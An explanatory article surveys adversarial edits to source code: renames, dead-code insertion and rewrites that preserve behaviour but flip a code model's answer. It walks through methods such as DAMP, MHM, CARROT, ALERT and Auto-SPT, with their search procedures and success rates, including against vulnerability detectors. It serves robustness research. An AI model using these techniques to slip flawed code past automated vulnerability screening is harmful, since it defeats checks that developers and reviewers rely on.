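# Adversarial edits to source code that still parse

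## What is an adversarial edit to source code, and what must it leave unchanged?

An adversarial edit is a small change to a computer program that preserves the program's behaviour but turns a machine-learning model's correct answer about it into a wrong one. The change may be as slight as renaming a variable or adding a line that has no effect. Such changes can mislead a model that reads programs as text, and researchers look for them mainly to test models. If a harmless rename flips the answer, the answer depended on the name, and the model had learned less about what programs do than its accuracy suggested.

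The model under test is the target model. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Security of Language Models for Code*, reviewed 68 papers on attacks and defences and divided the work of code models into understanding tasks, such as classifying a piece of code, and generation tasks, which produce new code or prose. Five tasks recur in the research on adversarial edits:

- vulnerability prediction: does this function contain a security flaw?
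- clone detection: do these two pieces of code do the same thing, however different they look?
- authorship attribution: which programmer wrote this file?
- summarisation: what does this function do, in a sentence of English?
- translation: what would this Java method look like in C#?

In *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) tested models on the first three. They used 27,318 C functions from the open-source projects FFmpeg and Qemu for vulnerabilities, pairs of Java methods for clones, and 660 Python files from a Google programming contest for authorship.

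If a company screens code with a vulnerability predictor, a malicious developer might rename a variable to change the prediction from "flawed" to "clean". Programmers also rename things all the time, so a model that is sensitive to names will make mistakes even when nobody is trying to fool it.

Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, attacked code2vec, a model that predicts a function's name from its body. For a Java function that sorts an array, code2vec correctly predicted "sort", with a probability of 98.54%. When they renamed one variable from `array` to `ttypes`, the prediction became "contains", at 99.97%. In another version, they kept the original names and added a declaration of an unused variable, `upperhexdigits`, and the prediction became "escape", at 100%. All three versions sort the array in the same way.

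### Why code is not like an image

Much of the early work on adversarial examples concerned image recognition, where an attacker adds a little noise to the pixels. Any grid of pixel values is an image, so adding noise always produces another image. The only constraint needed is a cap on how much any one pixel may change, which keeps the noise too faint for a person to notice.

A name in a program can't be changed by an arbitrarily small amount. No name lies one per cent of the way from `array` to `ttypes`. The model converts each name into a list of numbers, and a tester with access to the model can calculate which direction to move those numbers to make the answer worse, but the resulting numbers usually don't correspond to any name. Yefet and colleagues instead used the calculation to choose among whole names, then made the rename and checked the model's answer.

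The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its effect. Deleting one character can stop a program from parsing, while renaming every local variable in a long function can leave its behaviour unchanged. A harmless edit to code therefore has to be defined by something other than its size.

### From text to syntax tree

Take a Python function that adds up the prices below a limit:

```python
def total(prices, limit):
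    result = 0
    for price in prices:
        if price < limit:
            result += price
    return result
```

The call `total([3, 8], 5)` returns 3, because 3 is below the limit and 8 is not.

Python cannot run this text directly. As the language's reference manual explains under *Lexical analysis*, a component called the lexical analyser first breaks the file into tokens, the words and punctuation marks of the language. The line `if price < limit:` yields `if`, `price`, `<`, `limit` and `:`, plus a token for the end of the line. A grammar lays down how tokens may combine. One of its rules, roughly, is that an `if` statement consists of the word `if`, a condition, a colon and a block of statements. The parser applies these rules to the stream of tokens and builds a syntax tree, which records what sits inside what:

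```
function total(prices, limit)
├── result = 0
├── for price in prices
│   └── if price < limit
│       └── result += price
└── return result
```

Language models, unlike parsers, split code into subword tokens. For example, CodeBERT, a 2020 model that many of these experiments target, splits the single Python name `index2dict` into `index`, `2` and `dict`. One of the model's tokens may be only part of what the parser treats as a word, or it may span several words.

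### Five requirements

An edit to `total` can go wrong in five separate ways. From the most lenient requirement to the strictest:

1. The text splits into legal tokens. Renaming `result` to `result$` fails, since Python allows a dollar sign only inside strings and comments.
2. The text parses. Deleting the colon after `if price < limit` fails. The remaining tokens are all legal, but the grammar has no `if` statement of that shape. A test of this requirement is a parse check.
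3. The program compiles. Moving `return result` to the left margin fails. The parser still builds a tree, because a return statement is a well-formed statement wherever it stands, but the compiler then stops with the complaint that there is a `return` outside a function. A test of this kind is a compile check.
4. The program behaves the same. Changing `<` to `<=` fails. The new version compiles and runs, but it counts prices equal to the limit, so `total([3, 5], 5)` returns 8 where the original returned 3.
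5. The program looks natural to a reader. Renaming `result` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler` throughout fails. Every call returns what it returned before, but no programmer would give a running sum that name.

The difference between the second and third requirements surprises people often enough that Python's developers added a warning about it to the manual, in a change titled *Improve the docs of ast.parse regarding differences with compile()*. Their example is also a stray return statement. How much the compile check adds depends on the language. A Java compiler rejects an undeclared variable, whereas Python raises an error only when it runs the line.

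The fourth requirement, preserving behaviour, means that the results and effects must be the same on every input, which a few test runs can't establish. If `<=` replaces `<`, the call `total([3, 8], 5)` still returns 3, so a tester who tried only that input would accept the edit. Even a careful rename can change behaviour. If `limit` becomes `ceiling` everywhere inside the function, the same call still works, but a colleague's code that calls `total([3, 8], limit=5)` now crashes, because Python lets callers use parameter names. The rename would be safe in C, which doesn't allow this. As a precaution, Yang and colleagues rename only variables that the snippet itself defines, and only to names that occur nowhere else in it.

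If the original program works, an edit that meets any of the first four requirements also meets the ones before it. Naturalness, the fifth requirement, doesn't follow this order. The `<=` edit looks entirely natural but changes the program's behaviour, while the `qmp_async_cmd_handler` edit preserves the behaviour but looks unnatural. Naturalness comes last only because the researchers who require it also require the other four.

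### Two channels, and two ideas of a valid edit

*A Theory of Dual Channel Constraints* (Casalnuovo, Barr and colleagues, 2020) explains this split by describing code as having two channels. One specifies what the machine executes. The other, made up chiefly of names and comments, is where people learn what the code is for, and the machine ignores it. People rely on this second channel heavily because reading the name `quicksort` is much quicker than tracing the algorithm and recognising it. *NatGen* (2022), which describes a way of training code models, calls the two the formal and natural channels.

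The formal channel makes behaviour-preserving edits possible. Casalnuovo and colleagues compare "bread and butter" with "butter and bread". In English, the unusual order may hint at a joke, and almost any rewording shifts the meaning a little. In code, `i+1` and `1+i` can be exactly equivalent to the machine. Programmers still tend to use a few familiar forms, and a model trained on their code learns the same preference. An edit can therefore keep the formal channel fixed while changing the natural channel to a form that is rare in the model's training data.

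The channels overlap, though. An odd arrangement of loops makes code harder to read, just as an odd name does, so good names alone don't make an edit look natural. Casalnuovo and colleagues count familiar structure among the cues that readers use.

Two papers may both call their edits "valid" but apply the word to different channels. Yefet and colleagues require only the fourth requirement, that the edited program be semantically equivalent to the original. One of their successful edits renamed a variable in a C# program to `scsqbhj`. Yang and colleagues object that code of this kind would not get past a human reviewer. They cite a study of the Eclipse and Mozilla projects in which 21.7% of patches were rejected for bad names or breaches of coding convention. In their own example, a short C function checks whether a buffer is empty. An earlier renaming method, MHM, fooled the target model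 by changing `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`. Their method, ALERT, fooled it by changing `buffer` to `queue`. ALERT takes its candidate names from a masked language model, which is trained to fill in hidden words. Mu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluate-and-Purify*, include both channels in their definition: an adversarial example must be syntactically correct and behave the same as the original, and it must also follow coding conventions and use reasonable names. Chen and colleagues give a looser definition than any of these in their glossary, requiring only that the edit not significantly alter the meaning.

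Naturalness is also the hardest of the five to measure. Yang and colleagues showed four experienced programmers several edited versions of 100 short C functions, with the changed variables highlighted, and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that "the new variable name looks natural and preserves the original meaning". ALERT's edits averaged 3.95, and MHM's averaged around 2 (the paper gives both 2.18 and 1.86). *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* (2023) reports a user study of the same design, in which ALERT's edits scored about 4.5.

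Mu and colleagues got much lower scores when they used GPT-4 as the judge. Of the edits with which ALERT had fooled a CodeBERT vulnerability detector, GPT-4 gave 66% a score of 1 and another 30% a score of 2. These scores don't refute the high ones, because the two groups used different datasets and asked different questions. Yang's raters judged whether a new name fitted, while GPT-4 judged whether each name looked like an experienced programmer's choice. But the same method can score 4 or 1.4 depending on who judges and how, so this requirement is much less objective than a parse check.

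### What the tester can see, and how to count success

How hard it is to find an adversarial edit depends on the tester's access to the target model. In a white-box setting, the tester has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how changes in the input would affect the output. The method of Yefet and colleagues works this way, although they point out that a similar model may work in place of the target. A tester can train an imitation on the target's outputs, find edits that cause errors in the imitation, and try them on the target.

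In a black-box setting, the tester sees only the target model's outputs. *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) divides this setting into score-based and decision-based access. With score-based access, the model returns its confidence along with its answer, so the tester can tell whether an edit is helping. If a new name for `result` lowers the confidence in the right answer from 0.95 to 0.70, the tester can keep it and move on to the next variable. With decision-based access, the model returns only its answer, so the tester can't see any progress until the answer changes. Decision-based access is closer to what many deployed systems reveal, but the survey's table of threat models lists thirteen score-based works and only one decision-based work.

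A query is one request to the model, and the query budget is the number of queries the tester may make. Remote services charge for queries and limit their rate, and many near-identical programs may look suspicious. Search methods differ a good deal in how many queries they use. ALERT, which tries the most influential variables first, needed about half as many as a version of MHM that chose from the same pool of names.

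The standard measure of the outcome is the attack success rate. In the definition that Yang and colleagues use for ALERT, *X* is the set of programs that the target model *M* answers correctly and that contain at least one local variable to rename, and *x′* is the edited version of a program *x*:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{|\{x \in X : M(x') \neq M(x)\}|}{|X|}$$

The success rate's denominator excludes the functions the model got wrong before the edit, and there can be many of them. After training for vulnerability prediction, CodeBERT was right on only 63.76% of the test functions. ALERT's success rate against it, 53.62%, is a share of those correct answers. Accuracy over the whole test set would fall from about 64% to about 30%, or to somewhat above 30%, because functions without a local variable stay unchanged.

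The formula needs adapting for summarisation and translation, because many different outputs may be acceptable and a changed output need not be worse. For these tasks, Mu and colleagues define the effect as a marked drop in the probability that the model assigns to the correct output, which requires choosing how large a drop counts.

The formula also leaves out the five requirements. It only compares two answers, so an edit that broke the program would count as much as one that preserved it. Even among edits that preserve behaviour, a high success rate may come with damage to the natural channel. *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (2023) compared several renaming methods and found that the more effective ones generally produced less natural code. It suggests that MHM has a high success rate because strange names make the program unlike the code the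 model was trained on, and the model's answers are less reliable on such programs anyway.

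## Which edits stay grammatical by construction?

An edit stays grammatical by construction if the rule that generates it can only produce text that parses. Someone works out once that a kind of change is harmless, then writes a program to apply it to thousands of files. Nearly all early methods for finding adversarial edits worked this way.

No algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two behave the same. *Towards Robustness of Deep Program Processing Models* (2022), which introduced a tool called CARROT, therefore counts an edited program as valid if it can be produced from the original by a fixed set of rules meant to preserve behaviour. If each rule does preserve behaviour, so does any sequence of them, and the edited program needs no further proof of equivalence. This definition leaves out most equivalent programs.

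Asgari, de Koning and colleagues (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models*, counted 121 such rules in 45 studies. Metamorphic testing checks software when nobody knows the right output. For example, a tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.3 can still check that the program gives the same answer for π − 1.3. With a code model, the tester checks that the answer stays the same after a harmless edit. Renaming appears in 86.5% of the studies, dead-code insertion in 64.5%, control-flow changes in 58%, and comment edits in fewer than 10%.

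### The common edits on one function

Here is `total` again, after several edits at once:

```python
def total(prices, limit):
    subtotal = 0              # was: result
    if False:                 # dead code
        subtotal = 0
    for price in prices:
        if limit > price:     # was: price < limit
            if True:          # redundant branch
                subtotal += price
    return subtotal
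```

It returns the same result as before for ordinary numbers. But each edit is safe only under certain conditions, some of which are easy to overlook.

Renaming `result` to `subtotal` requires changing every occurrence in the variable's scope, the part of the program where the name refers to that variable. A tool that skips strings will miss occurrences in Python strings such as `f"Total: {result}"`, which contains code between the braces. The new name can't be a keyword such as `for` or clash with a name already in use. A parser won't catch a clash, because the grammar treats all names alike. If `result` becomes `price`, the running sum and the loop variable become the same variable, and `total([3, 8], 5)` returns 8 instead of 3.

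Strictly speaking, dead code never runs, but many papers also use the term for code that runs without any effect, such as the declaration of an unused variable. Either way, the new lines must go where the grammar allows another statement, and they must not affect the rest of the program. Asgari and colleagues list "add print statement" among the dead-code rules, but an extra line of output changes the program's behaviour. CARROT's version, `printf("")`, avoids this problem because it prints nothing. The choice of names also matters, because in Python even an assignment that never runs can change how a name is interpreted inside a function.

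A wrapper such as `if True:` needs a condition that always holds and has no side effects. In C and Java, a variable declared inside the new braces goes out of scope at the closing brace, so later lines can't use it. If the last line of a Java method becomes `if (true) return result;`, the compiler reports a missing return statement because its rules don't take the condition into account. It also rejects a loop that starts with `while (false)` because the body is unreachable, although it accepts `if (false)`.

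Rewriting a statement into an equivalent one is the largest and riskiest family of edits. Replacing `result += price` with `result = result + price` is fine for numbers. For Python lists, the first form changes the existing list and the second makes a new one, so other variables that refer to the old list no longer get the added items. Asgari and colleagues describe the standard conversion of a C-style `for` loop, which moves the update step to the end of a `while` loop's body. If the body contains `continue`, the new loop skips the update and may never finish. They also list splitting `if (a && b)` into `if (a) if (b)`. This changes the program's behavior if there is an `else`, which then attaches to the inner `if` and no longer runs when `a` is false. Yefet and colleagues kept to renames and unused declarations because other edits, such as reordering statements, need a deeper analysis of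 the program to guarantee that they are safe.

Changes to comments and layout look like the safest, since the lexical analyser discards comments and mostly ignores spacing. Line breaks are the exception in Python. If `return` is on one line and `result` is on the next, at the same indentation, the function returns `None` instead of `result`. These edits also can't affect some target models, such as code2vec, which reads paths through a syntax tree that contains no comments.

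### Why replacing a subtree is safe

The grammar of a programming language is, for the most part, context-free. It consists of rules that say what a symbol may turn into, for example:

```
statements → statement
statements → statement statements
statement  → if condition : block
```

A program is grammatical if some series of rule applications leads from the start symbol, *S*, to its tokens. Write ⇒* for "turns into, after any number of steps". Suppose that one stretch of the program, *w*, came from the symbol *A*, with the tokens *u* before it and *v* after it. Now take any other string *w′* that *A* can turn into. Then:

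$$S \Rightarrow^* u\,A\,v \quad\text{and}\quad A \Rightarrow^* w' \quad\text{together give}\quad S \Rightarrow^* u\,w'\,v$$

So the program with *w′* in place of *w* is grammatical too. Its derivation matches the original program's until *A* appears, then expands *A* into *w′* instead of *w*. This works because the rules for *A* don't depend on its surroundings, which is what "context-free" means.

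In the syntax tree, *w* is everything under one node, so the edit replaces a subtree with another of the same kind. In `total`, for example, `price < limit` can become `limit > price` because both come from *condition*. A rename replaces one name token with another. Inserting a statement is also such a replacement, because the longer list still comes from *statements*. Wrapping a line replaces one *statement* with a longer one that contains the old line.

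### How tools lose the guarantee

The argument applies to token strings and the symbols of the full grammar. Editing tools usually work with slightly different representations, and these differences cause bugs.

Replacing `x` with `a + b` in the expression `x * 2` should double the sum. Most tools store the program as an abstract syntax tree, a simplified tree that omits parentheses because its shape already records the grouping. The edited tree is correct, with a sum as the left operand of a multiplication. But if the tool prints the tree without restoring the parentheses, the text becomes `a + b * 2`. If `a` is 1 and `b` is 2, the result is 5 instead of 6. The text still parses, so a parse check won't detect the error. This doesn't contradict the replacement theorem, because the full grammar doesn't permit the swap. It requires the operand of a multiplication to come from a symbol that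 doesn't produce bare sums, which preserves the grouping. The simplified tree allows the swap because it merges that symbol with the others under the single heading "expression".

A related mistake comes from treating every statement as part of a list. In C, the body of an `if` can be a single statement without braces:

```c
if (price < limit) result += price;
```

If a tool inserts an empty statement (a lone semicolon) just before `result`, the semicolon becomes the whole body of the `if`, and the program still compiles but now adds up every price. If an `else` follows, the program won't parse. CARROT collects its insertion points from the syntax tree, which shows where each statement ends and whether it belongs to a list.

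Python's grammar depends on indentation, which the lexical analyser converts into tokens that open and close a block. A tool that wraps a line in `if True:` must therefore indent that line further. But if `return result` ends up at the same depth as the `if` inside the loop, the function still parses and compiles, but returns after looking at the first price. And if the tool shifts a block that contains a multi-line string, it adds spaces to the string.

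C has the further complication that a preprocessor rewrites the text before the parser sees it. Suppose that a C version of `total` uses a macro, a named piece of text that the preprocessor pastes in:

```c
#define ADD_PRICE result += price
```

If a tool renames `result` in the function but not in the macro, the file as written still parses, but compilation fails because the macro refers to an undeclared variable.

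Even without macros, the same line of C can parse in two ways, depending on earlier declarations. The line `a * b;` multiplies two variables and discards the result, unless an earlier line made `a` the name of a type, in which case it declares `b` as a pointer to that type. The earlier line is often in another file. Most of these experiments work on isolated functions, so their tools have to parse `a * b;` without it. If the parse is wrong, the tool may replace a subtree that the compiler would never have built.

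### Four ways to search

Rules define which edits are allowed, but they don't help find one that changes the model's answer. Even a single variable has thousands of possible new names. The early methods differ mainly in how they search for such an edit.

DAMP is the gradient-guided method of Yefet and colleagues. The position number under which a model stores a name has no useful gradient, so DAMP represents the name as a one-hot vector, $\bar v$, a list with one entry for every name in the vocabulary, which is 1 for the current name and 0 for the rest. It then takes a step:

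$$v' = \bar v - \eta \,\nabla_{\bar v}\, J(\theta, c, y_{bad})$$

Here *J* is the loss, which measures how far the model's output for the code *c* is from the wrong answer the tester wants, $y_{bad}$. The model's weights, θ, stay fixed, and η sets the size of the step. The result, *v′*, is a weighted mixture of many names. DAMP picks the name with the largest weight, checks that it doesn't collide with an existing variable, makes the rename and runs the model again. Against code2vec, DAMP tried the two best names and, if neither worked, took one more step from each.

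DAMP renames only one variable, or adds one unused declaration and searches for its name in the same way. This produced the answer the tester had chosen in up to 89% of cases, and some wrong answer in up to 94%. Code2vec has a vocabulary of whole names, so DAMP's replacements for it, such as `ttypes`, come from real code. The other two models in the experiments process names letter by letter, so DAMP could build any string that worked, such as `scsqbhj`.

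*Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* says that DAMP can't attack CodeBERT because it works only on models with one-hot inputs, but this is probably too strong. Looking up a row in a table is equivalent to multiplying the table by a one-hot vector, so the gradient exists for CodeBERT too. But CodeBERT splits names into subword tokens, so a search over whole names would need adapting, much as DAMP's search was adapted for models that read letters.

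The Metropolis-Hastings Modifier, or MHM, needs no gradients. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models*, adapted a standard method of random sampling to renaming. At each step, MHM picks a random identifier and a random new name, and asks the target model how probable it now finds the right answer. If that probability was *p* before the rename and is *p′* after it, MHM keeps the rename with probability

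$$\alpha = \min\left\{1,\ \frac{1-p'}{1-p}\right\}$$

If a rename lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.70, the fraction is 0.30/0.05, or 6, and MHM always keeps it. If the next rename raises the probability from 0.70 to 0.85, the fraction is one half, so MHM keeps it half the time. Accepting some backward steps lets the search escape dead ends, but it takes many queries. The new names come from a large preset collection and may be unrelated to the program, which is why Yang and colleagues found them unnatural.

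CARROT (2022) has six kinds of edit. Three rename variables, types or functions. The other three insert or delete an empty statement, a branch that never runs (such as `if(false);`) or a loop that never runs (such as `while(false);`). The idea for these statements came from compiler testing, where engineers add or remove dead code and check that the compiled program still behaves the same.

CARROT searches by hill climbing. In each round it produces several edited versions, queries the model on all of them, and keeps the one with the lowest probability for the right answer if that probability is lower than before. It uses a gradient to choose new names, preferring those whose embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent them inside the model) lie in the direction that increases the model's error fastest. Insertions have no such gradient because a statement is either there or not, so CARROT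 picks both the statement and its place at random. It becomes less likely to add another statement as insertions pile up. With renames alone, CARROT needed an average of 192 calls to the model for a successful attack, compared with 457 for MHM.

CARROT's safeguard against name clashes has a small gap, at least on paper. CARROT draws new names from the model's vocabulary, excluding the names it can rename, which are those the program defines. The formula doesn't exclude the names of library functions that the program calls but doesn't define, so a variable could receive one of those names and hide the function.

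DIP (Na, Choi and Lee, 2023) only inserts dead code. As Chen and colleagues describe it, DIP uses CodeBERT to find the positions where the program is most vulnerable to an insertion, whatever the target model is. From a set of candidate snippets, it then selects the statement that disturbs the code least, wraps it with an unused variable and inserts it. The wrapper is always the same, but the statement inside it varies, so DIP has far more material to insert than CARROT's three kinds of empty statement. Its search is weak because, as Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *HogVul*, it samples fragments at random and inserts them one after another, with little to guide it towards the ones that work.

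### The limits of handwritten rules

A fixed pattern is easy to recognise. Programmers rarely write `if(false);`, and a filter can delete it before the code reaches the model. Compilers already remove dead code as an optimisation, and *Towards Robustness of Deep Program Processing Models* concedes that a similar step before the model would very possibly defeat its insertions. Yefet and colleagues answer the same worry by pointing out that detecting unreachable code is undecidable in general, but this doesn't protect a tool that inserts the same three constructions every time. *Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns* (2023) criticises this dependence on handmade patterns and proposes GraphCodeAttack as an alternative.

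Published counts of the rules differ. Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-SPT*, count eight distinct rules in the earlier work they survey. Asgari and colleagues count 121, partly because they cover more studies and partly because they count variants separately, including fifteen ways of renaming. Either way, a programmer has to spend time writing and debugging each rule for each language.

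Auto-SPT uses a large language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, for that work. Hooda and colleagues show it five Python programs and a list of the rules found so far, and ask for a new rule that would apply to all five. The model then writes a program to apply the rule. They generate 20 versions of that program, run them on code that comes with unit tests, and keep the version that most often preserves the test results while moving the code furthest from the original, as measured by a clone detector. Finally, a search combines the rules and discards any result that fails the tests. The language model writes each rule once and an ordinary program then applies it, which is cheaper and more consistent than asking the model to edit every file.

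To see how well a language model writes such programs, Hooda and colleagues also had it implement four familiar rules, and compared the results with an earlier handwritten toolkit. The figures show on how many of 1,000 programs each version made a change and still passed the tests:

| Rule | Handwritten | Written by the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Rename variables | 989 | 760 |
| Restructure a condition | 680 | 458 |
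| Convert between `for` and `while` | 621 | 706 |
| Swap the `if` and `else` branches | 241 | 218 |

The paper describes the handwritten set and the language model's set as roughly equal, which is too favorable to the language model. Renaming is the simplest rule, but on at least 229 programs where the handwritten version succeeded, the language model's version either broke the code or left it unchanged.

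Auto-SPT gains most from its new rules. Hooda and colleagues measured how far apart a clone detector judged the original and edited programs to be, on a scale where 0 means the same behaviour and 1 means different. With the four handwritten rules, the average distance for a CodeBERT detector was 0.243. The language model's versions of those four rules raised it to 0.514, and 20 rules the model invented raised it to 0.947. For GraphCodeBERT, a related model, the rewritten rules made almost no difference (0.115 against 0.092), while the new ones reached 0.721.

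There are now many of these edits, but the guarantee is weaker because it rests on unit tests. The edits also look unnatural. The new rules have names like "Circular Buffer State Threading with Modular Iteration" and amount to obfuscation, and the word "obfuscator" appears in the prompt.

*Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (2026) uses a language model to write the inserted lines, aiming for edits that a developer might have made. The parser Tree-sitter finds the blocks of code, and the model is prompted to add one to four lines that have no effect to a given block and leave the original code unchanged. But the model returns the whole program as text, and the grammar does not ensure that it follows the instruction. The replacement argument therefore no longer applies, and a tool that works this way has to parse the result to check that it is still grammatical.

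## How does a masked language model propose new text for a program?

The early methods had rules for where a program may change, but they also needed a source of new text. MHM took names from a preset list, and these often didn't suit the program. A masked language model predicts hidden tokens from the text on both sides, so it can suggest text that fits the surrounding code. When used this way, it is called the filler model.

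### Filling one slot

To get suggestions for the last line of `total`, a tool hides the returned name and leaves everything else in place:

```python
def total(prices, limit):
    result = 0
    for price in prices:
        if price < limit:
            result += price
    return [MASK]
```

The filler model reads the whole function and computes a list of numbers for the slot, which summarises what the context suggests about the missing token. It compares this list with a stored one for every token *w* in its vocabulary (about 50,000 tokens for CodeBERT), which gives each token a score, $z_w$. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

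$$P(w \mid \tilde x) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_{v \in V} e^{z_v}}$$

Here $\tilde x$ is the program with the slot in it and *V* is the vocabulary. The tool takes the *k* most probable tokens, discards unsuitable ones, ranks the rest and substitutes them into the program. With *k* = 6, the list might look like this (the probabilities are invented):

| Token | Probability | In this slot only | As a new name for `result` everywhere |
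|---|---|---|---|
| `result` | 0.81 | the original | the original |
| `price` | 0.06 | returns the last price | clashes with the loop variable |
| `0` | 0.04 | always returns 0 | not a legal name |
| `total` | 0.03 | returns the function itself | works |
| `results` | 0.02 | crashes, as no such variable exists | works |
| `(` | 0.01 | doesn't parse | not a legal name |

Five of the six tokens parse in this slot, but only the original preserves the function's behaviour on its own. The model's two usable suggestions, `total` and `results`, preserve it only if the tool also changes the other two occurrences of `result`.

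The model can predict the missing text much better because it sees the code on both sides of the slot. When the slot is in `for [MASK] in prices:`, the next two lines both use `price`, so the missing name is almost certainly `price`. A model that reads only from left to right would have to guess the name before reaching those lines. For this reason, Yang and colleagues left such models, including CodeGPT, out of their experiments.

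### Why the suggestions need not be grammatical

*BERT* (2018), which made this way of training popular for English text, selects 15% of the tokens at random and has the model predict them. CodeBERT learns in the same way from program functions and their descriptions. The training loss, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains, is the cross-entropy on the selected tokens:

$$L = -\sum_{i \in H} \log P(x_i \mid \tilde x)$$

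*H* is the set of selected positions, and $x_i$ is the original token at position *i*. For the slot in `total`, the loss is −log 0.81, or about 0.21. Computing the loss doesn't involve a parser. If the model moved the probability from `results` to the opening bracket, the loss would still be 0.21, because it depends only on the probability of the original token.

The model learns a good deal of grammar indirectly. Nearly all the code it trains on parses, so a token that breaks the grammar is rarely the right answer, and training lowers its probability. But softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. An adversarial search also has to look past the top suggestion, which is usually the original token. It keeps whichever lower suggestion misleads the target model most, and that may be one that breaks the grammar.

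### When the model's tokens are not the program's tokens

CodeBERT builds its subword tokens by byte-pair encoding, which starts from small units of text and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair. The method ignores the programming language's tokens, so a subword may be only part of a language token or may span several of them, and both cases cause problems.

A name may need several slots, as `index2dict` does when it is hidden, with one for each of its three pieces. Suggestions that each look fine can then form an illegal name when joined. For example, `im` and `port` are both legal variable names in Python, but together they make the keyword `import`. Position matters too, since a `2` can appear in the middle of a name but not at the start.

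The filler model can also put several of the program's tokens in one slot. For example, `);` is so common in code that it may be a single entry in the model's vocabulary, though a C compiler reads it as two tokens. If the model replaces a variable name with `);`, the new text closes a function call and ends the statement.

For a rename, the tool can catch most proposals that won't parse by checking the assembled word, since any legal name that isn't a keyword will parse. If the slot held an operator or a bracket, the tool has to parse the result or rule out illegal tokens while it fills the slot.

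### Filling several slots

A masked model puts exactly one token in each slot, so the tool must choose the number of slots in advance. If it gives `index2dict` three slots, every suggested replacement will have three tokens. The tool could try one, two and four slots as well, but then it has to compare suggestions of different lengths. Multiplying the token probabilities favours short names, because every extra factor is below 1.

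The slots may also clash. Suppose that a tool hides the inner brackets in the call `total([3, 8], 5)`:

```python
total([MASK]3, 8[MASK], 5)
```

Square brackets make a list and round ones make a tuple, another kind of Python sequence, and the function returns 3 for both. Suppose the filler model gives square brackets a probability of 0.6 in each slot and round brackets 0.4. Drawing the two slots independently then gives a mismatched pair, such as `[3, 8)`, with a probability of 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%. The mismatched versions don't parse. The model may well have learnt that brackets come in pairs, but it reports separate probabilities for the slots, and in general

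$$P(w_1, w_2 \mid \tilde x) \neq P(w_1 \mid \tilde x)\,P(w_2 \mid \tilde x)$$

The tool can avoid this by filling one slot at a time. Once the first slot contains `(`, a second run of the model should give `)` a high probability for the other. This takes one run per slot, and the result can depend on which slot is filled first.

Other models can fill a gap with text of any length. CodeT5 (2021) uses a separate component, a decoder, to write the missing text one token at a time until it produces an end marker, so a single gap could become `s`, `running_total` or a whole statement. InCoder (2022) writes from left to right, but it trains on files in which a passage has moved to the end and a marker stands in its old place, so it reads the code on both sides of the gap before it starts to write. In both models, each new token depends on the ones already written, which makes brackets easier to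 match. But neither has the grammar built in, and because the length isn't fixed, the new text can stop halfway through a statement or repeat the code that follows the gap.

### ALERT: proposing names and searching among them

The slot the model fills can be part of a newly inserted statement, as in *Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns*, or it can replace an existing token. ALERT, the method that changed `buffer` to `queue`, replaces only variable names.

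For each piece of a name, ALERT obtains a list of likely tokens from the filler model. Combining the lists freely would produce too many names, since ten options for each of three pieces already make 1,000. ALERT generates 60 candidates for each occurrence of the variable. It then puts each candidate into the program, computes embeddings of the new pieces in context, and compares them with those of the original pieces by cosine similarity:

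$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

Here *a* is the list of numbers for the original name and *b* is the list for the candidate. A value near 1 means that the model represents the two names almost identically. ALERT keeps the best 30 candidates for each occurrence, pools them, and removes duplicates, keywords and illegal names. Because ALERT compares assembled names, it can remove some of the bad combinations that filling each slot separately produces.

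The similarity step is needed because a likely word may have the wrong meaning. Many names would fit the grammar and coding conventions in place of `buffer` in `return buffer->offset == 0`, but few of them suggest a buffer. However, similar embeddings show only that the model treats two words alike. For example, `min` and `max` may have similar embeddings because they appear in much the same places, even though they have opposite meanings.

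The next step is to decide which variable to change first. ALERT replaces one occurrence at a time with a marker for an unknown token and records how far the target model's confidence in the right answer, *y*, falls. It adds up these falls over all the places where the variable *v* occurs:

$$\text{importance}(v) = \sum_{i \in \text{pos}(v)} \big( M(c)[y] - M(c_{-i})[y] \big)$$

Here $c$ is the program, $c_{-i}$ is the program with occurrence *i* blanked out, and $M(\cdot)[y]$ is the target model's confidence in *y*. Suppose that blanking the three occurrences of `result` one at a time lowers the confidence by 0.02, 0.05 and 0.04, and that doing the same for the two occurrences of `limit` lowers it by 0.08 and 0.01. ALERT starts with `result` because its total is higher (0.11 against 0.09), even though the largest single drop comes from `limit`. Using the total makes sense because a rename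 changes every occurrence.

These scores are somewhat unreliable because some of the fall in confidence may come from the unfamiliar placeholder rather than from the loss of the name it replaces. *BERT* points out that its placeholder appears in pre-training but not in fine-tuning, the later training for a particular task. The same problem arises with any marker that the fine-tuned target model has rarely seen.

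ALERT then searches greedily. It tries every candidate for the most important variable and stops if one changes the target model's answer. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that lowers the model's confidence most and moves on to the next variable. This search can miss a solution, because the best name for `result` alone may not belong to the best pair of names for `result` and `limit`.

If the greedy search fails, ALERT uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of partial solutions. One solution might rename `result` to `results`, and another might rename `limit` to `bound`. Crossover combines these into a program with both renames, while mutation replaces one of the names at random. ALERT generates 64 offspring in each round, about 70% of them by crossover, and keeps those that lower the target model's confidence most.

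The second search raised the average success rate against the three CodeBERT models from 34.30% to 39.06%. Its largest gain was against GraphCodeBERT on authorship, from 46.79% to 61.47%. It also nearly tripled the number of queries. Yang and colleagues report that the greedy search alone used 82.57% fewer queries than MHM with the same pool of names. The full method used about half as many queries as MHM.

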